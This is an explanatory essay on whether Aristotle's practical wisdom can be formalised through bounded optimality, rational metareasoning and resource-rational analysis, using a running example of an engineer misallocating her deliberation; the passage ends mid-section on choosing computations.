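# Can practical wisdom in AI agents be formalised as the best use of limited thought?

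## What is practical wisdom, and what would it take to formalise it?

Practical wisdom (in Greek, *phronesis*) is the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation, with a true grasp of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle wrote the classic account of it in the fourth century BC, and in the past few decades philosophers, psychologists and teachers of medicine, nursing and business have taken it up again. Part of the ability concerns thinking itself: a wise person judges which questions deserve thought, how long to think about them and when to let someone else settle them. Artificial intelligence researchers face a similar problem because every computer has limited time and memory. One of their answers is bounded optimality. An agent has this property if it runs the program that performs best on average, given its machine and a set of environments. Formalising practical wisdom would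 mean defining it, or some part of it, that precisely.

Suppose an engineer has one evening to choose a new printer and decide whether to exchange her pension, which guarantees a fixed income for life, for a lump sum invested in shares. The exchange cannot be reversed. She spends three hours comparing two printers that differ by ten pounds in price and hardly at all in quality. She then reads the pension offer for ten minutes and signs it without ringing her brother, who is a pensions adviser.

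Her arithmetic is fine, and she wants sensible things, a printer that works and a secure old age. She went wrong only in how she used her thought. She chose the wrong thing to think about, giving the evening to a question on which the worst possible answer would have cost her ten pounds. She also misjudged when to stop. She kept comparing printers long after she had anything left to learn, and she put the pension papers down while a second reading could still have changed her mind. Finally, she settled a matter alone that her brother understood better. This was a failure of deferral, which means handing all or part of a decision to another person or system, or asking before acting. Share prices may rise and leave her richer, but she still spent the evening unwisely.

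Aristotle discusses each of these judgments in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In Book III he limits deliberation, or thinking about what to do, to matters a sensible person would deliberate about. This excludes the solstices, the finding of treasure and, for a Spartan, the best constitution for the Scythians, since no effort of his could bring it about. Aristotle expects more deliberation where the rules are less exact, so navigation requires more than gymnastics. Deliberation stops when a person meets an impossibility or traces the means back to something he can do himself. He must simply perceive some things, such as whether this is bread, and if he deliberated about those too he would "go on to infinity". On deferral, Aristotle says that people consult others on important questions when they distrust their own ability to decide.

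### Goal, manner and time

Book VI separates practical wisdom from two other kinds of intellectual excellence. Scientific knowledge, in Aristotle's sense, concerns what could not be otherwise, and whoever has it can demonstrate it from first principles, as in geometry. Craft concerns making, and its end is the thing made, such as a house or a statue. Practical wisdom concerns action, where acting well is itself the end. Aristotle supports the division by observing that the young can become good mathematicians, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because it depends on familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to acquire. He adds that Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable things but could not see their own advantage, and that someone who knows light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less able to produce health than someone who knows only that chicken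 is healthy.

Practical wisdom differs from craft in how we judge deliberate errors. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose is a better potter than one who spoils it by accident. But if the engineer had known that the pension deserved the evening and rushed it anyway, she would have been less wise than if she had rushed it by mistake.

Aristotle thought practical wisdom was open to calculation, even though it is so tied to changeable particulars. He called the part of the soul that handles such matters "the calculative", and he took deliberating and calculating to be the same thing.

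In chapter 9, Aristotle defines good deliberation as a kind of correctness in thinking, which he arrives at by ruling out the alternatives. Good deliberation is not scientific knowledge, because nobody inquires into what he already knows. It is not guesswork, because guesswork is quick and involves no reasoning. Nor is it opinion, because a person with an opinion has already made up his mind, while a person deliberating is still searching. Aristotle then adds conditions to specify which kind of correctness he means.

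Good deliberation must aim at a good goal, since a clever bad person can work out how to get exactly what he wants and end up with a great evil. The reasoning must also be right, because a false premise can lead to a correct conclusion, as when a patient misreads two labels and the errors happen to lead him to the right bottle. Finally, deliberation must take the right amount of time. Aristotle holds that someone who deliberates for a long time to reach a conclusion another person reaches quickly has not yet achieved excellence.

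The condition of time links this ancient text to modern theories of limited thought, but only weakly. Aristotle gives it about a sentence and does not explain how to work out how long is long enough. He does not mean that faster is always better, since in the same chapter he repeats the saying that one should deliberate slowly and act quickly on the result. He may mean how long deliberation takes or when it happens. His example is about duration, but another English translation of *Book 6* has the good deliberator reach the conclusion "at the right time", which could equally refer to the moment. The engineer's case involves both, since three hours was too long for a printer and eleven at night was a poor time to start on a pension. Even so, the condition implies that two people with the same good goal, sound reasoning and answer can differ in how well they deliberated solely because of the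 time their thinking took.

### The four functions, and attempts to measure them

Modern psychologists have tried to define practical wisdom precisely enough to study it. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, divide it into four functions. An example from *Practical wisdom in medicine* helps illustrate them. A physician suspects that a close colleague has turned up drunk, and must choose between reporting him at once and talking to him privately first.

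The constitutive function is seeing what matters in a situation, here that patients may be in danger and a friendship is at stake. The integrative function is weighing values that conflict, such as loyalty and honesty, and sometimes finding a response that serves both. The blueprint function supplies a general picture of a good life, which the physician can use to judge how much each value should count. The fourth function is emotional regulation. By this, Kristjánsson and colleagues mean that the physician checks whether her anger or embarrassment fits the facts, and adjusts her reading of the situation if it does not. They do not mean that she uses reason to suppress her feelings.

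The list doesn't include stopping or deferring. The integrative, blueprint and emotional functions all involve metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, but they steer the moral content of that thinking. A person could perform all four functions well but take a month to do so, during which the colleague would go on operating.

Attempts to measure practical wisdom have the same gap. Kristjánsson, Darnell and colleagues (2020), in *Phronesis*, ran a pilot with 285 adult students and 207 pupils aged 15 to 17. Participants read two dilemmas, one about friends who cheat in a test and one about whether to dismiss a friend who is the weakest worker, and the researchers scored their answers against those of an expert panel. Questionnaires covered the other components, using empathy and perspective-taking as proxies for emotional regulation, and the importance of moral qualities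 to a person's self-image as a proxy for the picture of a good life. The team used structural equation modelling, which checks whether a proposed pattern of hidden variables could have produced the observed scores. The four components fitted a model with one overall phronesis factor, and people who scored higher on that factor also described themselves as more helpful.

That is encouraging but weak evidence. Nobody observed how the participants behaved. For the pupils, the researchers had to move one scale from identity to emotion before the model fitted reasonably well, and one index of fit still missed the cut-off they had set. They also dropped a questionnaire on wise reasoning because it produced a negative variance, an impossible value that suggests a measure does not suit the model. It measured whether people had taken time to get others' opinions and had double-checked whether they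 might be wrong, which made it the pilot's closest measure of stopping and deferring.

*Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson, 2025) started again with 189 items written for the study and 1,998 people who matched the UK population in age, sex and ethnicity. This time the researchers derived the components from the answers instead of deciding them in advance. They found ten where the theory predicted four, and the ten replicated in new samples of 997 people in the UK and 988 in the US. When they tried to group the ten under the theory's four functions, the statistical procedure failed to reach a solution in either country. This may only mean that the model was too complex for the data, so it does not refute the four functions, but they now look more like a theorist's way of dividing up practical wisdom than four separate faculties in a person.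 Overall scores still correlated with flourishing and predicted it two months later.

Two details of the 2025 work bear on formalisation. People who were good at identifying the virtues at stake in a story were no more likely than others to report careful deliberation. Seeing what matters and thinking hard about it may therefore be separate abilities, or the gap may arise because the first was measured by a scored test and the second by self-report. The largest component, moral deliberation, is measured by agreement with statements such as "I make sure to gather all the details before forming an opinion". More thinking always earns a higher score on such a scale, so Aristotle's slow deliberator would do very well.

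Not everyone accepts that the functions belong together. In *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson compare the four-function model with a rival on which practical wisdom is a single ethical expertise, and "courage" is just the name for that expertise when it is applied to danger. They also report that the philosopher Christian Miller doubts one trait could do so many different jobs. Practical wisdom is complex on either model, and any formula will probably capture some parts of it better than others.

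A more basic objection, from a 2021 paper by Kristjánsson and colleagues, is that nobody can reduce phronesis to an algorithmic procedure because it is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They also count cost-benefit analysis among the ways of thinking that displaced phronesis after the Enlightenment, so a mathematical theory of phronesis can look like another attempt to replace it. But they present the irreducibility as part of what "thick" means and do not argue for it separately. Their objection is most plausible against a rulebook that fixes the right act in advance for every situation. A more modest formal theory could set a standard for how much thought a decision deserves, given what the agent knows and cares about, and leave moral perception to the agent.

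### Expected utility and the price of thinking

The usual starting point for such a standard is expected utility. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. The best action is the one with the highest total.

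In the pension example, let utility be yearly income in thousands of pounds. Keeping the pension gives 12 for certain. Suppose the exchange gives 14 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 8 = 11.6, which is less than the 12 from keeping the pension, so the engineer should keep it. If she dreads poverty, the utility of 8 will be much further below that of 12, and the case for keeping the pension will be stronger.

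But after ten minutes' reading, she may have put the chance of the good outcome at 0.9. The exchange then comes to 12.6 + 0.8 = 13.4, and signing is the correct choice by the same formula. The formula worked properly both times. The error came earlier, when she settled for a probability that another hour, or one phone call, would have corrected. The textbook calculation takes the probabilities as given and ignores the time and effort needed to get them, so it leaves out the judgments about what to consider, when to stop and whom to ask. A theory of those judgments has to treat thinking as a kind of action too, made up of computations. A computation is one step of thinking that can change what an agent believes or chooses, and that uses up time or other resources.

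The resources used in thinking are hard to measure in people but easy to count in a reasoning model. A language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. It is usually measured by the number of tokens, each of which takes time, electricity and money.

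If the engineer handed both decisions to an agent built on such a model, she could see afterwards how many tokens it used on the printer and on the pension, and whether it asked her a question before signing anything. She could then measure Aristotle's condition of time in tokens, although the count alone would not settle whether the agent used them well.

### Three tests

A formal theory could be elegant and still fail to capture practical wisdom. Three tests help to show whether it succeeds.

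One requirement is guidance. Given a description of a case, the theory must yield a definite answer about what good judgment recommends there. Aristotle raises the difficulty at the start of Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics. He grants that we should exert ourselves neither too much nor too little but as the right rule requires, and adds that someone who knew only this would still not know what to do, like a sick person told to take whatever a skilled doctor would prescribe. "Think for as long as it is worth thinking" has the same defect. To meet the requirement, a theory would have to give the engineer advice such as "give the printer five minutes, and ring your brother before you sign."

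Another is feasibility, meaning that a real agent must be able to follow the advice with the time, memory and knowledge it has. An instruction to work out every consequence of every option is definite, but no person or machine could carry it out. A method for deciding how long to think is also infeasible if it takes longer than the thinking it was supposed to save.

The last is exclusion, which means that the theory must not count plainly unwise conduct as wise. Aristotle's clever bad man is the standard example, since he deliberates quickly and correctly towards something terrible. Conduct is plainly unwise if nearly everyone who understood the case would call it foolish or wicked. Thoughtful people disagree about many hard choices, and a theory should not fail for taking a side in one of them.

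It is easy to pass one of these tests by giving up another. If a theorist requires the utility function to reflect what is truly good, the theory excludes the clever bad man, but it gives no guidance to an agent that does not already know what is truly good. It is then as uninformative as the advice to do whatever the medical art prescribes. If the theorist lets the agent supply any utility function it likes, guidance becomes much easier, but the theory no longer excludes the clever bad man.

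## What do bounded optimality and rational metareasoning say?

Researchers who study bounded optimality and rational metareasoning take the utility function as given and work out how an agent with limited time and memory can get the most utility. Bounded optimality is a property of a whole program. Rational metareasoning means choosing computations one at a time, weighing how much each is expected to improve the final decision against the time and memory it uses. Both ideas go back to the 1950s, when Herbert Simon complained that economists' models of rational choice assumed an unrealistic ability to compute.

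### Satisficing, type II rationality and the price of delay

Simon, an economist and psychologist, objected that economists described people as always finding the best option, although real people have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. He thought a sensible person often satisfices, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five.

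The engineer would have saved most of her evening by choosing a printer this way. But a satisficer needs some way to set her threshold. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) grant that researchers could calculate the best threshold for certain problems, and that Simon's work describes many real people and policies well. But they found no general method in his work for designing a limited agent.

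The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. An agent has "type I" rationality if it obeys decision theory, however long that takes, and "type II" rationality if it maximises expected utility after accounting for the time and effort spent deliberating. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) trace the distinction to a 1952 paper. In 1968 Good applied type II rationality to chess programs, which must decide which lines of play to examine more closely.

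Eric Horvitz worked on medical computing at Stanford. Doctors' problems often call for networks of linked probabilities, and in the worst case an exact calculation on such a network takes far longer than a patient can wait. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) therefore weighed the value of knowing more about the patient against the drawbacks of finding out, which include delay and any trouble the doctor has in following the explanation. By this measure, a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis.

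Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman consider a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody puts her on a ventilator, she may go into cardiac arrest. But if doctors put her on one unnecessarily, they may need a long time to wean her off it, and she may catch pneumonia in the meantime. They should use the ventilator only if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. A computer can keep refining its estimate of that probability, but the benefit of ventilating a patient in respiratory failure shrinks as time passes. Horvitz and colleagues therefore define the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the treatment decision minus the harm from the delay.

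Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the same accounting to each step of a search. Their Othello program chose which position to examine next by how much doing so was likely to improve its move. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions by the same rule, so the advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine.

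### Four standards of rationality

Several AI researchers, including Horvitz, were using the phrase "bounded optimality" by the mid-1980s, but nobody had defined it exactly. Russell and Subramanian did so in 1995, beginning by separating it from three other standards. Chess under tournament rules shows how the four standards differ.

A perfectly rational player makes the move with the highest expected score at every instant, given what it has seen so far. It need not know what its opponent will do, but it has to work out its own best move instantly. No such player exists, because computing a move takes time.

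An agent has calculative rationality if it eventually returns the choice that was right when it began thinking. A program that searches every line of play to the end meets this standard, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose the game on time before it chooses a move. Russell and Subramanian thought that most AI research of their day aimed at calculative rationality, and that engineers then used trial and error to make the results usable.

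Metalevel rationality is their reading of Good's type II rationality. For each move, a metalevel-rational chess player carries out the series of computations that leads to the best move before the clock runs out. Choosing that series is often harder than choosing the move, and the standard doesn't count the computation needed to choose it.

A game-playing program can miss a winning move and still be bounded-optimal, as long as no other program on the same computer would score more points across the range of games it is likely to play.

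The engineer with the pension offer could in principle meet any of these standards. If she were perfectly rational, she would know whether to sign as soon as she opened the envelope. If she were calculatively rational, she would reach the right answer, but perhaps months after the offer had lapsed. If she had metalevel rationality, she would divide this evening between the printer and the pension in the best possible way, without spending any time working out how. If she were bounded-optimal, she would have habits such as spending five minutes on small purchases and never signing anything irreversible on the day it arrives. Over the decisions she is likely to face, these habits would have to serve her better than any others she could manage to follow.

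### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian's definition fits on one line:

*l*_opt = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* in *L*_M

*M* is the machine. It runs a program one time step at a time, and at each step it takes in an observation and produces an action, which may be to do nothing while the program is still working. *L*_M is the set of programs that *M* can run, and *l* is any one of them. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of everything that happens when *M* runs *l* in an environment drawn from **E**. "Argmax" picks out the program with the highest value, which is called *l*_opt.

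A perfectly rational agent maximises the same quantity over every possible way of responding to observations, including responses that no program on *M* could produce in time. Russell and Subramanian call a response feasible if some program on the machine gives it at the right moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires that some program gives the answer eventually.

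Because bounded optimality ranges over programs, some program always meets it. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them does at least as well as all the others. But eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian admitted that they were "not yet ready to announce" which of them was best at chess. So the definition passes the test of feasibility for the agent, which can run its program, but not for the designer, who may have no way of finding it.

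Choosing a program differs from choosing an action in two main ways. First, time spent thinking does not have to be penalised separately, because a program that thinks for too long produces a worse history and so scores less. Second, the designer chooses one program for many cases, so the best program may do the wrong thing in some of them. For example, a five-minute rule for small purchases may still be the best rule even though it will occasionally lead to buying a dangerously faulty printer.

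Philosophers made a similar shift, from judging single acts by their consequences to judging general rules by theirs, but their reasons had little to do with the difficulty of calculation. Russell and Subramanian find a closer match in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how a philosophy department settles on a procedure for admitting doctoral students. Like Dennett, they conclude that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

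In game theory, the limits on a machine can change what is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if they cooperate, but each can do better by betraying the other. If unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, the only stable outcome is that they betray each other. If both players are simple machines, limited in memory rather than speed, a stable and largely cooperative outcome also exists when they have few enough internal states for the number of rounds.

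The definition does not determine what the agent should want. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside both the agent and its environment, and say that it "defines the problem to be solved by the designer". The agent may carry a copy of the function but does not have to. If a designer supplies a swindler's utility function, the bounded-optimal program is the one that swindles most successfully of all the programs the machine can run, so the definition alone fails the test of exclusion.

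Bounded optimality also doesn't depend on how an agent reaches its actions. Russell and Subramanian count what an agent does, not what it thinks, "or even whether it thinks at all". Aristotle's patient, whose two misread labels led him to the right bottle, scores as well that day as a careful reader. Over many days and bottles he does much worse, because errors rarely cancel out. Bounded optimality can therefore explain why sound reasoning usually leads to better results, but under this standard sound reasoning has no value apart from those results.

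### Three procedures under three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian proved their theorems for a very simple kind of agent. It has a set of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its output. A program is a list of procedures that the agent runs in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the agent acts on the output of the highest-quality procedure it has finished. If it has finished none, it gets no reward.

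Their example has three procedures. The quick one has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the medium one has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the slow one has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The table gives the expected score of five programs under a deadline of exactly 6 seconds, under a penalty of 0.05 per second of thinking, and under a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

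| Program | Deadline at 6 s | Cost of 0.05 per s | Deadline between 0 and 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Medium | **0.50** | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| Slow | 0 | **0.35** | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.25** |
| Quick, medium, then slow | 0.20 | 0 | **0.25** |

With a known deadline, the agent should run only the best procedure that will finish in time, which here is the medium one. If it ran the quick procedure first, the medium one would finish at 7 seconds, a second too late.

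With a steady charge and no deadline, the agent should run the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the charge for its time. The slow procedure is best, at 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35. Every procedure here gains 0.1 of quality per second, so the slow one stays best for any charge below 0.1. Above that, the charge exceeds the quality for all three.

When the deadline is uncertain, the slow procedure finishes only if the deadline falls after 7 seconds, which has probability 0.3, so it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium procedure finishes half the time and scores 0.25. If the agent runs all three in order, it finishes the quick one at 2 seconds and the medium one at 7, but never the slow one, which would end at 14 seconds. The agent gets 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which has probability 0.5, and 0.5 if it falls later, which has probability 0.3, so running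 all three scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian name the quick procedure followed by the medium one as the best program, but by their own formula it only ties with the medium procedure alone. A small change breaks the tie. If the quick procedure had quality 0.3, the pair would score 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, and no single procedure would score more than 0.25. When an interruption may come at any time, it can be better to get a rough answer first and then improve it. If the engineer may have to leave the house at any moment, she should settle on a provisional answer about the pension, such as not signing yet, before she starts reading thoroughly.

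They tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 recognisers, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose quickly with running time at first, then levelled off. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of recognisers outperformed the best single recogniser by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the gaps between letters became more irregular. Because the accuracy curve was assumed, the simulation is weak evidence about real post offices, but it shows that the optimal program can be worth having.

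The theorems assume that the designer knows how good each procedure is, but in practice someone has to learn this from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is off by at most δ, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ, with high probability. But the guarantee covers agents that repeatedly meet the same kind of problem, and the cases that teach practical wisdom resemble each other much less than the letters on a mail sorter's conveyor belt do.

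### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster chip may call for a different program. Computer scientists had already faced this difficulty when comparing algorithms for tasks such as sorting. They ignore small differences in speed and ask how running time grows with the size of the problem.

Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. A program *l* has this property if there is some fixed number *k* such that *l*, on a machine *k* times faster, does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. Formally, for every rival program *l*′ and every complexity *n* above some minimum,

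*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**)

where *V*\* is the lowest score that a program gets in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the faster machine. A program that passes is basically sound and needs only better hardware. The definition would mean little if *k* were enormous.

A designer who gives up exact optimality no longer needs to know in advance what kind of time pressure the agent will face. The designer can join the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on into one program that runs them in order. With the three procedures above, the combined program does nothing at first, then runs the quick procedure twice, then the slow one. On a machine four times faster, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the quick procedure followed by the medium one reaches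 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so the combined program is never behind. Four times the speed is always enough if each program is optimal for its deadline, because the last program needed has a deadline less than twice the time available and the earlier deadlines add up to less than that one, making the total less than four times the time available.

The combined program still has no rule for when to stop if nothing interrupts it. When each second of delay makes the result less valuable, Russell and Subramanian have to give the program a target quality at which to act. That target is Simon's threshold, except that the designer can now calculate it from how quickly the value falls. It is easy to make a computer four times faster but impossible to do the same for a person, so this relaxed standard suits designing machines better than assessing people.

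### What one more thought is worth

An agent in the middle of a decision has to choose between doing one more computation and acting, so it needs a criterion for that specific choice rather than a ranking of programs. The engineer faces this choice after her ten minutes with the pension papers, when she puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.9 and values the exchange at 13.4, compared with 12 for keeping the pension.

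Suppose she thinks a second reading has a 0.75 probability of raising her estimate to 1 and a 0.25 probability of lowering it to 0.6. These average out to 0.9, as they must if 0.9 is her current estimate. If her estimate rises, she signs and expects 14. If it falls, the exchange is worth only 11.6, so she keeps the pension and has 12. Before reading, she can therefore expect 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 12 = 13.5. The reading is worth 0.1, or £100 a year for life, less whatever an hour of her evening is worth.

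Now suppose the reading could only move her estimate to 0.8 or to 1. At 0.8 the exchange is still worth 12.8, so she would sign either way. Thinking has value for a decision only if it might change what the agent does, so the reading would leave her better informed but have no value here. After counting the hour, its net value is negative.

The calculation uses the engineer's own estimate of how far she might be wrong, so an overconfident agent can follow the rule and still think too little. If she were certain of her 0.9, the second reading would have no value in the calculation and, under the theory, she would be right to sign at once.

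In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) extend this to a whole train of thought. Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. She can run computer simulations that each roughly estimate the damage to one city, but she doesn't have time to run them all. Deciding which simulation to run next, or when to stop and give the order, is a metalevel decision problem.

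The manager's problem of choosing which simulations to run and when to stop has the same structure as a one-player board game. The position on the board is her belief state, the probabilities she currently assigns to serious damage in each city. Her moves are to run a simulation or to stop deliberating. Each simulation changes her belief state in a way she can predict only probabilistically, and brings a small negative reward. The only other reward, a large one, comes when she stops. It is the expected utility of the best evacuation order given her beliefs at that point.

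The value of a computation *c* in a belief state *b* is the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent performs *c* and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The definition includes later computations because a single simulation may never be reassuring enough to cancel an evacuation, although two together might be. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value and stop when none has a value above zero.

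If every computation costs the same amount, the score of any policy for thinking takes a simple form, which Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove as a theorem:

expected score = E[ max_i μ_i − *c* × *N* ]

Here *N* is the number of computations the agent performs before it stops, *c* is the utility lost with each one, and μ_i is the expected utility of action *i* according to the agent's beliefs when it stops. E is the average over everything the computations might reveal. The agent receives the value of its best option at the end, minus *c* for each computation.

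An agent that followed this rule perfectly would meet the standard of metalevel rationality. The rule gives more guidance than "think for as long as it is worth thinking", because it gives a definite answer for any belief state once someone has specified the costs, the utilities and the likely effects of each computation. Computing that answer is usually intractable. A designer can avoid some of the difficulty by solving the metalevel problem approximately in advance and installing the solution as a fixed policy. The agent then just runs a program, so the question is again how good that program is for its machine.

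### From machines to minds

Psychologists took up the theory, until then advice for engineers, because it seemed to offer a way to settle an old dispute about how rational people are. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others had documented dozens of ways in which people depart from logic, probability theory and expected utility. Yet people manage a range of problems that long defeated computers. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second, and Callaway, Gul and colleagues put Kasparov's rate at three. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people's errors and their skill both come from having limited computation. This limit forces them to use shortcuts, which sometimes fail, and has also made them very good at allocating what little computation they have.

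An earlier programme in psychology, the rational analysis that John Anderson proposed in 1990, explained human behaviour as a good adaptation to the environment and assumed as little as possible about the limits of the mind. It could not account for errors that come from those limits. Lieder and Griffiths add the limits back in, and call the result resource-rational analysis. Their central formula is a version of bounded optimality for single decisions:

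*h*\* = argmax ( E[*u*(result)] − E[cost] ), over all strategies *h* that the brain can carry out

The cost is an opportunity cost because time and attention that go into one decision are not available for the next, so the same strategy has a higher opportunity cost on a busy day. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the work of solving this equation, leaving people with simple strategies that are roughly right for the situations they usually meet. They do not suppose that anyone solves the equation in their head.

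A researcher first describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. She then proposes a set of elementary mental operations and the effort each requires, derives the strategy that best balances accuracy against effort, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, she revises her assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and repeats the process. One of the method's successes is its explanation of satisficing. For certain decisions in which information takes effort to obtain, the optimal strategy is to take the first option above a well-chosen threshold, so Simon's shortcut follows from the theory.

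The last step is also the weak point, because when people deviate from the optimum, a researcher can look for a further limit that would make the deviation optimal, and with enough freedom she will find one. Lieder and Griffiths accept that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present the approach as a method for producing exact hypotheses rather than a finished standard for judging human thought. The method is only as convincing as the experiments that fix in advance which thoughts are possible and what resources each one uses.

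Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) ran experiments of this kind on planning. They could not observe thought directly, so they had participants carry out each step of planning with a mouse click. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web and had three moves to collect as many points as possible. Every place in the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, hidden until the participant clicked on it. Participants had to wait three seconds after each click, and at first they could look only one step beyond places they had already revealed. They could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked. The researchers treated the task as a metalevel decision problem with more than four billion belief states and computed the optimal way to click.

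In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per round than the optimal planner would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. They clicked on the path that currently looked best 81.5% of the time. The optimal planner does so 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click, and a random clicker does so 52% of the time. Like the optimal planner, people tended to stop when one path was clearly ahead of the next best, but they reacted to the size of the lead much less than they should have. The optimal model predicted the clicks better overall than any simple rule did. It was the best fit for 45 participants, while 41 were closer to a simple rule of exploring the most promising path first.

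Other versions of the task changed where the large gains and losses lay. People glanced at every path before going further when these were all on the first step, and followed a path right to its end when they were all on the last. Each was the best strategy for that version. Once the researchers allowed clicks anywhere, people began at the far end and worked backwards if the large stakes were there. With similar stakes everywhere, they worked forwards from the start more often than the optimal planner did (92% of clicks against 76%), although this reduced their performance very little.

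This is good evidence that people can adapt the direction of their thinking to the problem, which no single fixed rule would explain. However, the conditions were favourable. The screen kept a record of everything, so participants didn't have to remember it, and what they revealed by clicking was reliable. They also had many rounds of practice with immediate feedback, which people don't get when choosing a pension.

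The experiment also assumes two things that practical wisdom would have to supply. The researchers decided what was worth aiming at by offering a cent for every two points. They also estimated the cost of a click from each person's behaviour instead of measuring it independently. The model therefore assigns a high click cost to a participant who gave up after looking at two places, and it cannot show that she should have looked further.

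## How should an agent choose what to think about?

An agent should think about whatever is most likely to improve its choice, after allowing for the time and computation the thinking takes. A thought that could not change the choice is therefore wasted, however much the agent learns from it. This rule is hard to apply because whether a thought could change the choice depends on all the options at once.

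Suppose the engineer has some savings to invest for a year and is comparing two funds. Fund A will gain £1,000, give or take £100. Fund B will gain either £300 or £1,300 with equal probability, so its expected gain is £800. She is leaning towards A. A report on A is worthless to her, because even the worst news would leave its gain at £900, still more than she expects from B. A report on B is worth £150, because it has an even chance of revealing a gain of £1,300, and she would then switch to B and make £300 more than she expects from A.

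Game-playing programs have often spent their time on the favourite in this way. Many of them, including strong Go programs, choose a move by playing out thousands of simulated games. A popular rule called UCT simulates next whichever move has the highest score on this formula:

average result so far + *c* × √(2 log *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of simulations run from the current position, *n* is the number that began with this move, and *c* is a constant. The second term gives a bonus to moves that have been tried less often, while the first favours moves that already look good. The rule comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and pays for every pull, and so has good reason to avoid machines that seem poor. A program that simulates a move loses only computing time, and it loses the same amount whether the move is good or poor.

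Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, point out that a program that chooses its simulations with a bandit rule is designed to avoid regret over moves it only simulates, so it can be slow to discover that a neglected move is better. Hay and colleagues add that bandit rules include no way to decide when to stop simulating and act. Their own programs chose each simulation by its estimated effect on the final decision, and did better than the bandit rule both on simple one-off choices and at Go.

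An agent should still sometimes examine the option it currently favours. In the experiments with the cartoon spider, hidden places on the path that looked best could hold losses large enough to change the choice.

### No option has a fixed claim on attention

Hay and colleagues show with a small example that an agent can't always choose the best computation by scoring each option separately and examining the one with the highest score. This method does work for a standard kind of bandit problem. A theorem that John Gittins published in 1979 guarantees a suitable score for each machine, which depends only on what the gambler knows about that machine.

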